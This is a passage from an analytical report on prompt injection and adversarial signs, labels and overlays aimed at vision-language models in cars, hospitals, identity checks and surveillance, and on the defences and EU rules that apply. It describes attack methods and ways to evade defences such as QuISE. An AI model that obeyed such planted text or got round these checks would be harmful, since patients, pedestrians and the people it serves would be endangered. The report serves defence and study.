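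| Identity checks | The attacker's own document or selfie | Unknown, but the task is easy to guess | Many, if the service allows new sign-ups | An ordinary forgery or a deepfake |
| Surveillance | Being in view | Usually unknown | Few, and without feedback | A mask |

The cost of an attack differs little between the sectors. Printing a sign or adding a word to a file costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is the time spent finding wording that works.

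Burbano and colleagues count an attack as a success even if it only slows the vehicle or makes it abandon its task. But anyone can stop a driverless car by stepping in front of it. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, recalls that Kyle Vogt, founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, had a series of videos of people doing this to test the cars. Using a sign instead has two advantages, which would matter more to a saboteur than to a prankster: the attacker can be somewhere else when it works, and the sign might affect every passing car that runs the same model.

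Clusmann and colleagues name cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors engaged in cyber warfare as possible attackers of hospitals. Zhang and colleagues, who tested surgical video, describe a similar range, from criminals who deploy ransomware to states that want to disrupt medical infrastructure. Criminals who want money have little reason to use injection, because ransomware lets them lock a whole hospital out of its records and demand payment, whereas a false diagnosis earns nothing by itself. Injection makes more sense for someone who wants to harm a particular patient or undermine trust in a hospital, so insiders and states seem more likely to use it. There are far fewer of these attackers, but they are also less likely to switch to a more profitable crime.

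Identity checks are different because a forger can add injection to the simpler crime of submitting fake cards instead of replacing it. If a forger submitted 100 fake cards, a system that failed about as often as the strongest public models in the test described earlier would accept 25. Hidden text that fooled the model on a tenth of the other 75 would gain the forger seven or eight more accounts for almost no extra work. These numbers are partly invented, and the text might also draw attention to cards that would otherwise have passed. Still, this is probably the sector where attackers have the most reason to use injection.

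Few things work better than a mask for a thief who wants to hide from a security camera. A mask works on old and new cameras, and the thief doesn't have to know what the system is set up to detect. Text would be more useful to someone who wants the camera to report something false about another person, which a mask can't do.

### What attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compares academic attacks on machine learning with what security staff see at work. Many adversarial perturbations rely on gradients, which show how a model's output shifts when its input changes slightly. The team, which includes people from Meta and the Norton Research Group, found no evidence that real attackers had used them. Phishing pages got past a commercial detector with simple tricks that security staff had known for decades. The team admits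 that it is nearly impossible to prove that no attacker has used gradients.

They also argue that attackers have to get past a whole system, not just a model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, can block most attacks. The number of queries is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solutions.

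These findings give more reason to doubt that attackers would use adversarial patches than that they would use prompt injection. Writing a false word on a picture needs no gradients and is the kind of simple trick that Apruzzese and colleagues say real attackers prefer. Signs meant to fool vehicles can take more work, but the comparison with SceneTAP suggested that even these don't always need an elaborate search. If attackers do leave the four sectors alone, the difficulty of the technique is probably not the main reason.

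### Reported incidents

Lists of "real-world" attacks on AI can include attacks that were not malicious. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, a collection maintained by the non-profit MITRE. One category covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, some of them against systems in production. It is often unclear who would want to carry out the same attacks maliciously. The attack shown at a security conference in March 2026, in which a passport caused a system to leak customer records, is similar, but a security company carried it out against a research set-up.

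Robots and vehicles have a similar record. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey from August 2026, lists where researchers tested each attack. They tested CHAI in simulation and in physical scenes, and PINA, a prompt injection attack on navigation agents, only in simulation.

The best evidence that people use prompt injection for gain comes from the web. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" that the group reported in December 2025. Hidden text on the page was meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement by claiming that a compliance team had already checked it. Unit 42 found 22 techniques for building such injections on live pages, with aims that included unauthorised payments and destroying data. However, it knows of no confirmed case of an injection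 getting an advertisement past a working AI reviewer. Earlier cases were mostly minor, such as job applicants hiding a request to be hired in their CVs.

Most of what Google found was also minor. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known kinds of injection. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, it mainly found individual site owners running experiments or pranks, without the advanced methods described in recent research. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although the total could still be small. The search also produced an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them from articles about prompt injection.

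The security company Forcepoint ran a separate investigation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tools.

These searches provide little evidence about attacks that use pictures. Google worked from the text of web pages, so it would probably have missed an instruction that appeared only inside an image. It also left social media, where people post far more photographs, for a later study. The advertisement case is still relevant because an AI reviewer decides what to let through, as does a model that checks passports or looks for fake faces. Fraudsters who try prompt injection against ad reviewers may well try it against these models too.

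The lack of known incidents is more reassuring in some sectors than in others. If a sign caused a robotaxi to crash, investigators would have the camera footage and a strong reason to examine it. A doctor who corrects a wrong draft report has little reason to suspect hidden text, and if injected text stops a surveillance model from raising an alert, there is no alert to prompt an investigation. Many of the exposed products are also new or not yet on sale, so attackers have had few targets.

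### Computed signs on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one car's traffic sign recognition system in real driving conditions.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025, had a very different result in a broader test. It tried published attacks on four commercial car models, and 28 of the 30 combinations of attack and target failed. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. Since 2/30 is also 6.67%, the two combinations that worked must have worked every time. An attacker who picked a car at random would probably fail, but one who could first test the signs on the right car might have a reliable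 attack.

A likely reason for the failures is that commercial systems remember signs. Once such a car has recognised a stop sign, hiding the sign a moment later achieves nothing. To see how much this matters, let a patch hide the sign with probability p each time the system processes an image, and let the system process n images as the car approaches. If the outcomes are independent, the patch hides the sign throughout with probability

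pⁿ

With p = 90% and n = 10, this is only about 35%. But memory can also help an attacker who wants the car to recognise a sign that isn't there. A fake sign that works on an image with probability q needs to work only once, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 10% and n = 10, the result is about 65%. Images of the same sign a fraction of a second apart are far from independent, so the real difference would be smaller. The example is still relevant to prompt injection, because an attacker who uses a misleading notice adds something to the scene. A car that stores what it has read could be more exposed to such an attack than one that doesn't.

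The study of commercial cars is good evidence that laboratory success rates can fall sharply on real products, but it can't show how far they would fall for a sign with an instruction on it. Success on the commercial cars was about an eighth of what the original papers had reported, and there is no good reason to expect the same ratio for CHAI, which reached 81.8% in the driving test. The commercial study tested computed patterns, which often depend on details of the network that the researchers used to design them. Models that can read interpret words in much the same way, so written instructions may carry over better. However, a driving company can put independent checks between the model and the car's controls, which could lower the success rate, and the CHAI tests had none.

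### Researchers' warnings and the sceptics' reply

Two members of the CHAI project spoke mainly about what could happen. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the project, told UC Santa Cruz that as robots with vision-language models reach the real world, "security has to be a core consideration". Luis Burbano, the first author, said the attack "could be a real threat to embodied AI" because it works in the physical world.

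The medical researchers sound more alarmed, perhaps because their models did worse. In EKFZ for Digital Health's *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, the pathologist Sebastian Försch says that when tissue slides carried text labels, it was "as if the AI models completely forgot or ignored the trained knowledge". Jan Clusmann, the first author, says the models give such text too much weight even when it is wrong. Jakob Kather, who works on clinical AI at TU Dresden, says that showing what a model can do is not enough and that "we need to specifically identify what it cannot achieve yet". Kather and Försch want medical experts to check every AI result before anyone uses it for an important decision.

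Rafay Baloch, founder of the security firm RedSec Labs, told Ismail that CHAI was "a wake-up call, not a crisis", because vehicles combine cameras with radar, lidar and other logic. He still wants further checks that let sensor data override a misleading sign. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said in the same article that all driving relies on trust in the surroundings, and that a false sign can fool people too.

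Sceptics' main objections are that the research tests general-purpose models, uses single images and leaves out backup sensors. The first is fair for cars but weaker for medicine, where most of the specialised models in the largest test did no better than general ones. The second applies to CHAI's street photographs, but CHAI also made a moving simulated drone land in the wrong place, and false text misled models that processed surgical video. The third is the most convincing, but only for vehicles. Hospitals have no backup sensor like lidar to check a false label on a tissue slide, so they rely on a pathologist, who may miss the error.

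The researchers and the sceptics disagree mostly about how much the rest of the system can make up for the model's weakness. Neither side claims that the models themselves are safe or that anyone is attacking these systems now.

### Do newer models resist better?

The fairest comparison is between an older and a newer model in the same test. The table shows such pairs from the experiments in earlier sections. Lower figures are better, but only figures in the same row are comparable because each test measures something different.

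| Test and measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical video: fall in accuracy, as a share of the clean score | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 70% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 38% |
| Cancer images: share of detections lost | Claude 3 Opus: 54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 48% |
| Smart glasses: refuses the task | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 100% | Gemini 3 Flash: 4% |
| Smart glasses: describes a person negatively | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 77% | Gemini 3 Flash: 92% |
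| Smart glasses: slants an event | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 4% | Gemini 3 Flash: 31% |

The surgical result is a real improvement, although Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost more than a third of its accuracy. The difference between the Claude models is too small to mean much with 18 patients. In the smart glasses test, the newer Gemini almost stopped refusing its task but became more likely to make false statements about people and events. A developer may therefore fix one kind of injection while another gets worse. In spring 2026, a one-word false label on a skin photograph still reversed nearly every correct diagnosis by three leading models.

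A model whose filters block some medical images isn't necessarily better at resisting false text in the images it accepts. Gemini 1.5's safeguards had kept it out of the 2025 cancer study, but both Gemini models accepted every video in the later surgical study, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of comparatively weak filters. Qwen 2.5-VL censored 7% of its outputs, yet it lost the most accuracy to false text.

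All of these figures are averages over single attempts, or over a few repeats. A persistent attacker cares more about whether at least one attempt succeeds. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, fell for a targeted injection at least once in more than 30% of test cases when the attacker had ten attempts. The figure isn't specific to images. If every attempt had the same independent chance q of success, then

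1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.30

This gives q ≈ 3.5%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 97%.

The real attempts may not have been independent. If an attack succeeds at least once in ten attempts on 30% of cases, its average success rate could be anywhere from 3%, if it succeeds only once on each of those cases, to 30%, if it succeeds on them every time. At 30%, retrying would not help the attacker. The skin test was closer to the upper end, because repeating a query almost always produced the same wrong diagnosis. A buyer therefore needs developers to publish both the average success rate and the rate after ten attempts.

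For a mistaken note on a slide, the average success rate is the right figure, because nobody rewrites the note until it works. Success after many attempts matters more for online identity checks, where a fraudster can keep opening new accounts. It also matters wherever an attacker can practise on a copy of the model, as CHAI did before printing a sign. The car's operator may then encounter only the attempt that works.

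The developers don't expect better models to end the problem. OpenAI said in December 2025 that such attacks can probably never be ruled out completely, according to The Decoder. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't "solve" indirect injection once and move on.

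## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Editing misleading words out of a picture can correct about 70% of the errors they cause in a VLM, and checks outside the model can block some of the most dangerous errors. But no published defence seems to stop these attacks completely while still letting the model read the text it needs. Several defences have been tested only against attackers who did not know about them.

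### Text that the system needs

The simplest defence would be to remove all writing from the image. A car would then be unable to read a detour notice or a flagger's sign at roadworks. A model for tissue slides would lose the pathologists' labels, which may well be right most of the time, and a model that checks passports would lose almost all the information it is meant to check.

Burbano and colleagues discuss two simple defences against CHAI. The first is authentication, or accepting instructions only from people the system can identify. They argue that this works only for a closed group, such as a household sharing a smart speaker. Nobody can list the people allowed to give instructions on a public street or in a disaster zone. The second is to filter out text or stop the model from reading it, which removes much of the reason for using a VLM. They cite videos of autonomous vehicles struggling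 with flaggers' signs, which suggest that cars need to read such signs better. In their view, a vehicle has to judge whether an instruction suits its physical state, surroundings and mission, which is a sensible goal but still lacks a method.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) includes a defence that tells the model to ignore all instructions in the scene and follow only the operator's task. This rule has little downside in a closed setting such as a workbench, where only the operator should be giving instructions, but on a road it would make a car ignore a flagger directing traffic.

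A defence therefore needs two scores, one for the attacks it stops and one for the genuine instructions it leaves intact. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) evaluates its defence on both, but most studies measure the attacks stopped much more thoroughly.

### Changing the words before the model reads them

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) first tested which property of misleading text lowers accuracy. They gave two open VLMs 600 pictures containing such text, each with a question. Average accuracy was 88.9% on the clean pictures and 57.1% with the misleading text. Changing the text's appearance, for example by blurring, rotating or shrinking it, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, recovering about 24% of the loss. Changing or removing its meaning, for example by substituting a neutral word or random characters, raised accuracy to 86.6%, recovering about 93%.

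This may help explain why quick fixes work poorly. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested three on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: telling the model to treat the picture as data, blurring the picture slightly, and supplying a transcript of the text in the picture. None brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models, even though the attacker had not adapted to the defences.

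QuISE changes the meaning of text in the picture. Given the earlier warehouse photograph, in which a sheet on an open door reads "This door is locked", the VLM lists the text and a separate text-recognition program locates it. The VLM then picks out the text that could affect the answer to the operator's question. Software makes two copies of the picture and replaces that text in each with a different word unrelated to the question or the scene. If the VLM gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original picture.

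The table shows the share of correct answers on 8,558 attacked pictures. The middle column is for a simpler defence, which prompts the model to look for suspicious text or logos before it answers.

| Model | No defence | Look for suspicious text first | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% |
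| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% |

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused. It also made about 1% of the answers that had been right despite the attack wrong.

The loss of accuracy depends on whether the task involves reading. On clean pictures of aircraft, food and everyday objects, QuISE turned no correct answer into a wrong one in 9,006 attempts. On questions that require reading text in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its usual score. It would have kept about 40% with a single edited copy, so the second copy prevents much of the loss.

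Lu and colleagues do not report how much delay their procedure adds, but it needs at least six VLM calls when the picture contains relevant text: one to list the text, one to select from it, one to vet the replacements and three to answer the question. The delay would probably be acceptable in a hospital or a bank, but it would be too long for a moving car.

The evaluation of QuISE also did not include an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker might get past it in at least two ways. The VLM under attack decides which text matters, so the attacker might word the text so that the VLM leaves it alone. QuISE also returns the original answer if any step fails, so it might be enough to use lettering that the VLM can read but the text-recognition program can't locate.

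A more basic problem is that QuISE can't distinguish false signs from genuine ones. Suppose a flagger holds up a "Stop" board on a road that looks clear. With the board's text replaced by unrelated words, the model may well answer "go" for both copies, and QuISE would then override a genuine order. The clean tests did not cover this case.

Hospital software could also use the same editing to show the model's answer with and without the pathologist's note, and prompt someone to look again when the two differ. The models in the pen-mark study seldom gave such warnings themselves.

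### Which protections survive when text becomes pixels?

Products also receive untrusted text outside images, such as an earlier medical report or the header of a scan. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called Pictionary, which turns such text into a picture before the model reads it. The defence relies on VLMs' training, which teaches them to obey typed instructions but mostly to describe pictures. In the paper's tests, six models given a typed instruction and a conflicting pictured one followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often.

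They then tested Pictionary on simulated banking tasks for AI agents, using every attack that automated tools and paid human testers had found, including attacks designed against the defence. They counted an attacker as successful in a case if any of these attacks worked. The attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

In November, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* which commands still work when models receive documents as page images instead of text. They gave six models 191 documents with questions, in both forms, and hid one of three commands in each. The commands were to add a marker after the answer, to put the answer in a set format, or to replace it with a fixed phrase. The table shows the share of responses that carried out the command, first for text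 and then for page images.

| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 72% → 11% | 99% → 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 72% → 0% | 30% → 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 98% → 60% | 31% → 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% → 4% | 62% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% → 1% | 89% → 7% | 4% → 0% |

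Using page images instead of text lowered nearly every attack success rate, but the protection depended heavily on the model and the command. Of the three commands, replacing the answer is the closest to forcing a false diagnosis, and Qwen3-VL-8B still followed it most of the time. Larger type and higher resolution each raised that command's success rate by more than 25 percentage points. When the command was on a separate page, attempts to make Qwen add a marker succeeded 37 points less often through page images than through text if the attacker had one try, but only 3 points less often with eight different tries. GPT-5-nano remained much harder to attack through images.

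The models kept 93% to 102% of their usual score on the documents' original questions. When a question required combining two passages, Qwen kept only 62% of its usual score, while most of the other models lost little or nothing.

Gemini could transcribe over 90% of the pictured commands to add a marker or change the format, but in the same test it carried out only 38% of the marker commands and 58% of the format commands. It carried out all of them when the user gave permission to follow the document's instructions, so illegible text doesn't explain the protection.

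Zhang and colleagues point out that Pictionary offers no protection when the untrusted content is already a picture, so it doesn't help with camera images or scans. The effect it relies on may also fade. When Zhang's team trained three open models on harmless instructions shown as pictures, injections in images succeeded 13 to 19 points more often. Developers who teach a driving model to obey road signs might weaken the same protection.

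Converting an image to text can also make a model more likely to follow an injected command. Qwen carried out about 1% of the marker and format commands when it received page images, but 42% when it received a text-recognition program's transcript of the same pages. Some identity-checking systems extract the text from a passport and pass it to an agent, which may make the agent more likely to follow an injection than if it had received the photograph.

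The third consequence is that a defence meant to hide writing should change the pixels before the vision encoder processes them, as QuISE and the blurring filter for wearable cameras do. Liu and colleagues instead prevented the rest of Qwen from using the tokens at the place where the command appeared. Typed commands then stopped working, but the success rate of pictured ones fell only from 53% to 47% for adding a marker and from 79% to 76% for changing the format. Pictured commands still worked because the encoder had already spread them across the tokens for the whole page.

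### Patch detectors and better sign classifiers

Defences for driving models often target computed patterns instead of readable words. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that tries to reconstruct each camera image. Large errors concentrated in one area suggest an adversarial patch, which the software covers with a grey mask. If errors are spread over the image, which suggests an adversarial perturbation, the software searches for words to add to the prompt to bring the model's attention back to the scene. The driving model doesn't need retraining.

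The defence improved scores only slightly. It raised the average score of Dolphins, a driving VLM, from 52.5 to 56.3 out of 100 on questions about traffic signs with patches on them, as graded by another AI model. On clean images, the score rose from 55.6 to 56.1. Under the strongest perturbations, a combined score over six kinds of question rose from 40.9 to 41.7, but answers about traffic lights got worse. The detector correctly classified images as clean, patched or perturbed 72% of the time.

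The system processed 0.44 frames per second, or one frame about every 2.3 seconds, although Peng and colleagues describe it as fast. A car at 50 km/h travels over 30 metres in that time, so this version is too slow for urgent driving decisions. The prompt search adds about a tenth of a second per frame, since the system processed 0.46 frames per second without it. The model causes most of the delay, so a faster one would help.

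They did not test readable commands. A neatly printed "Proceed" sign looks much like other signs, so the detector might well classify it as clean. A detector sensitive enough to mask that sign could also mask genuine notices.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) instead uses a VLM only while training a small, fixed sign classifier. The VLM describes each kind of sign, for example as a red octagon that requires a stop. A text encoder turns the descriptions and the signs' names into vectors, and training pulls the classifier's representation of each sign towards the matching vectors. The developers then discard the language components, so the method adds no delay in the car.

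The team tested four networks on two collections of traffic signs, using misleading shadows, patches of light and printed patterns. Accuracy on these altered images improved in every combination of network and collection. For ResNet-18 on German signs, it rose from 61% to 74% under shadows, and accuracy on clean pictures rose from 96% to almost 100%. Clean accuracy fell in only one of the eight combinations, by 0.2 points. The team also attached a printed pattern to a real speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. The four networks recognised the sign in 12 of 16 cases, up from 6.

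Here too, the attacks were not readable commands, and the researchers computed them on other networks. MohajerAnsari and colleagues didn't test attackers with direct access to the classifier, which they leave for future work. The classifier can only choose from a fixed list of signs, so it can't obey "Proceed", however well someone designs the lettering. These tests don't measure that advantage. The classifier also can't understand a flagger's handwritten notice, so a car that uses it would need another way to read unusual messages.

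### Checking a judgement against the findings

In the cancer-image study, asking a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer mostly failed because both processed the same false text. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) found a similar problem in medical multi-agent systems, in which several language models discuss a case. They gave the models 591 written exam cases, each with an added passage arguing for a wrong answer. With Llama 3.3, these passages changed 52% of a single model's previously correct answers to the attacker's choice, and 61% of a team's. Discussion gave little protection because every member of the team had read the same passage.

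The researchers also noticed that a model that had followed the false passage usually rejected it when asked to check it separately against the patient's findings, and they based their defence on this. After the system answers, one model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A second model decides whether any judgement supports the system's answer. If one does, the second model checks every judgement against the findings, software removes those the findings don't support, and the system answers again.

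The attack success rate fell from 61% to 7% for the Llama team and from 27% to 4% for a team built on the newer Qwen3.8. The Llama team's accuracy on clean cases barely changed, from 81.4% to 81.2%. When the record was not sorted first, one of the attacks, a note claiming that a team of specialists agreed, succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%, because the checker could use the note as evidence for its own claim.

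Sakib and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who adapt. An attacker who could see the answer and rewrite the passage up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The defence makes an extra call for every sentence, which costs about $2 per 1,000 records. The paper doesn't report the delay, but it could add up in a long record.

The defence also removes some true notes. A correct note raised the Qwen team's accuracy from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence. On the hardest set of questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence and to 52% with it. The checker can confirm only information it already has, so the defence discards the most help on the questions where the system is least accurate on its own.

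All of these cases were text. The defence also assumes that the findings in the record are true, so it wouldn't catch a false "no bleeding" overlay on a surgical video. A version for images would have to get the findings from the image without the added text. Editing out the text first, as QuISE does, might make this possible, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.

### Safeguards outside the model

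A safeguard that doesn't rely on the model's judgement can still work when the model has been misled. Zhang and colleagues note that such system-level designs can offer stronger, sometimes provable, guarantees but take a lot of work to build. No one seems to have published tests of the four safeguards below against misleading text in pictures, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

**Limits on outputs.** A developer can restrict what the model's answer can change. A driving VLM could have permission to slow the car but not to release it from a stop. A model for X-rays could move a patient up the queue but not down, and one for security footage could add alerts but not cancel those from an older detector. This adds almost no delay, and clever wording can't get around the limit because ordinary software enforces it. But an attacker can still cause needless stops and false alarms. The model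 also becomes less useful. For example, it couldn't release the car when a flagger waves it through a red light.

**Checking against radar or lidar** lets software reject a path that would hit something these sensors detect. Even without an attack, the check may sometimes cause unnecessary braking. Many autonomous vehicles already carry the sensors, so the extra delay should be small, but a camera-only car would need new hardware. An attacker could instead aim for a wrong but physically safe action, or feed false signals to the lidar. Researchers have done the latter, but it takes more equipment than a printed sign.

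**Signed medical images.** A scanner can compute a short digital fingerprint of each file and sign it with a secret key. The computer that runs the model checks the signature and rejects any file that has changed. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't affect the model's accuracy on unaltered images. It should stop someone who adds text on the hospital's server or on the way to a cloud model. It won't stop a dishonest clinic that adds text before signing, and it can't detect a wrong note on a glass slide. Hospitals would also have to check the signature before any software resizes or compresses the file, which changes the fingerprint.

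**Human review.** A clinician or security guard can compare the model's answer with the picture. This is the slowest safeguard, and automation bias can weaken it. Radiologists could reduce that bias by recording their own reading before opening the model's draft, but this would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

### A "Proceed" sign and five checks

Suppose a car has stopped for people at a crossing, and someone at the roadside holds up a sign reading "Proceed". In CHAI's tests, a driving model followed this word in one colour scheme but not in another. The table shows how a car with five checks might handle the sign.

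| Check | What should happen | How the sign could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | Unrelated words replace "Proceed", and the model answers from the scene | The software fails to locate the lettering, so the original answer stands |
| The driving model | It gives the pedestrians more weight than the sign | The attacker has found colours and wording that work |
| Limits on outputs | The VLM has no power to release the car from a stop | The developer has granted that power so that the car can obey flaggers |
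| Lidar and radar | Software rejects a path that leads into people | A parked van hides the people from the sensors |
| Remote operator | A person looks at the camera view and refuses | The car never asks, because no earlier check raised a doubt |

Some invented numbers show how much the last barriers matter. Suppose the developer has let the VLM release the car, the model would follow the unedited sign 80% of the time, text editing prevents 70% of those errors, and the sensor check misses 1% of dangerous paths. If the failures are independent, the sign sends the car towards the pedestrians with probability

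0.8 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0024, or about 0.24%

If the attacker defeats the text editing, the probability rises to 0.8%, which is still low. But if the sign directs the car down an empty street it shouldn't enter, the sensors detect no obstacle, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. An attacker can also choose a place where several checks are weak at once, such as a crossing behind a parked van, so the failures may not be independent.

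A genuine flagger's sign has to pass the same checks. If each of the five checks wrongly blocked 2% of genuine signs, again independently, the car would fail to respond to about 10% of them (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). The checks would add safety, but they would also leave cars stranded and lead to calls to the company's operators.

### Which defence suits which sector?

For cars, the sensor check is the most valuable of these defences because it works quickly and protects against the worst outcome. A robust fixed classifier can handle standard signs, and the VLM can interpret unusual ones with limited control over the car. Editing text takes several extra model calls, which is too slow for urgent decisions, though it might work for a drone that can hover while it chooses where to land.

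Hospitals can usually tolerate a few more seconds of delay. Signatures suit images sent between clinics, servers and cloud models. Comparing the model's answers with and without the text suits slides with notes that were written in good faith but may be wrong. The method of Sakib and colleagues fits written reports better than images. A clinician still has to examine the image, because none of these methods can confirm that an unaltered scan shows what the model reports.

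Companies that check faces can avoid much of the risk of prompt injection by using a vision encoder with a simple classifier, which detected spoofs about as well as a VLM in the Idiap experiments. For identity documents, the best protection is probably to give the component that reads them no access to other customers' records and no power to approve an account. A prompt that warns the model about hidden instructions offers much weaker protection.

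For surveillance, a company could run a fixed detector beside the VLM and prevent the VLM from cancelling the detector's alerts. It could also add the filter tested with smart glasses, which targets commands rather than false labels. Anyone planning to act on a written summary that accuses a person of something should watch the footage first.

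## What do the rules for vehicles, medical devices and biometric systems require?

No rule in the four sectors seems to explicitly require a test of whether text in a picture can mislead a model, but several are broad enough to require one. The broadest is the robustness duty in the EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply yet. When it does, it won't cover some of the most exposed systems, including most online identity checks, but it will cover face search systems that can't follow instructions.

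### The AI Act's robustness duty

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Paragraph 5 of the robustness duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting their weaknesses. The threats it lists include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An instruction on a sign or in a scan fits that description, as does an adversarial patch.

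Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, particularly those caused by interaction with people. A pathologist's incorrect note would seem to be such an error, whether or not it counts as prompt injection.

But Article 15 doesn't specify a test. It requires measures "appropriate" to the risks and sets no maximum attack success rate. Makers must declare their system's accuracy, but the article doesn't plainly require them to declare its accuracy on images with false labels. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with machine learning research. Because Article 15 uses the term "adversarial examples", a maker might test only computed pixel changes and argue that it had dealt with them, though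 such tests reveal little about the system's vulnerability to injected text.

Technical standards could close this gap, but they are late, which is one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, applies these duties from December 2, 2027 to systems with listed sensitive uses (Annex III), and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Annex I).

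If the first unit of a product model goes on sale before the relevant date, the maker can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on August 2, 2030. Replacing the language model inside a product might well count as a significant change, so products that are updated often may not stay exempt for long.

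### Which uses count as high-risk?

Under Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I has two sections, and Article 15 applies directly only to products in Section A.

| Use | Route to high-risk status | Does Article 15 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Annex I, Section B | No |
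| Diagnostic model that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | From August 2, 2028 |
| Searching a database for a face on CCTV | Annex III | From December 2, 2027 |
| Phone lock or online identity check | Usually none | No |
| Camera alerts for weapons or fights | Usually none | No |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use lane assistance as an example of a safety component. It counts if a malfunction could steer the car into a collision, even if the carmaker sells it as a convenience. A model that chooses a car's path would presumably count too. But vehicle and drone laws are in Section B, so the EU has to write matching requirements into those laws before manufacturers have an equivalent duty.

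Medical devices are in Section A but may not stay there. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B, but not medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move them too. The Commission also has until August 2, 2027 to specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to limit duties such as those in Article 15.

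All of this rests partly on the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, says the Commission planned to adopt final versions by the end of 2026.

### Vehicles: is a printed sign a cyberattack?

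UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to test their protections before an authority approves the vehicle. It is mandatory for new cars in the EU. The United States, Canada and China have not joined the 1958 agreement under which countries apply it.

The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A carmaker could argue that a printed sign isn't such a threat, because it doesn't break into a system or send an electronic message. An approval authority could reply that a camera is an electronic component and that the attacker has chosen its input. The regulation's list of threats mostly covers things such as false messages, software updates and remote servers, but carmakers must also assess other relevant risks. The list can also change. In 2023, countries adopted a supplement,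 UNECE's *UN R155* (2023), to improve its explanations and examples of spoofing. An authority could therefore reasonably ask for tests with misleading signs, but the regulation doesn't clearly oblige it to.

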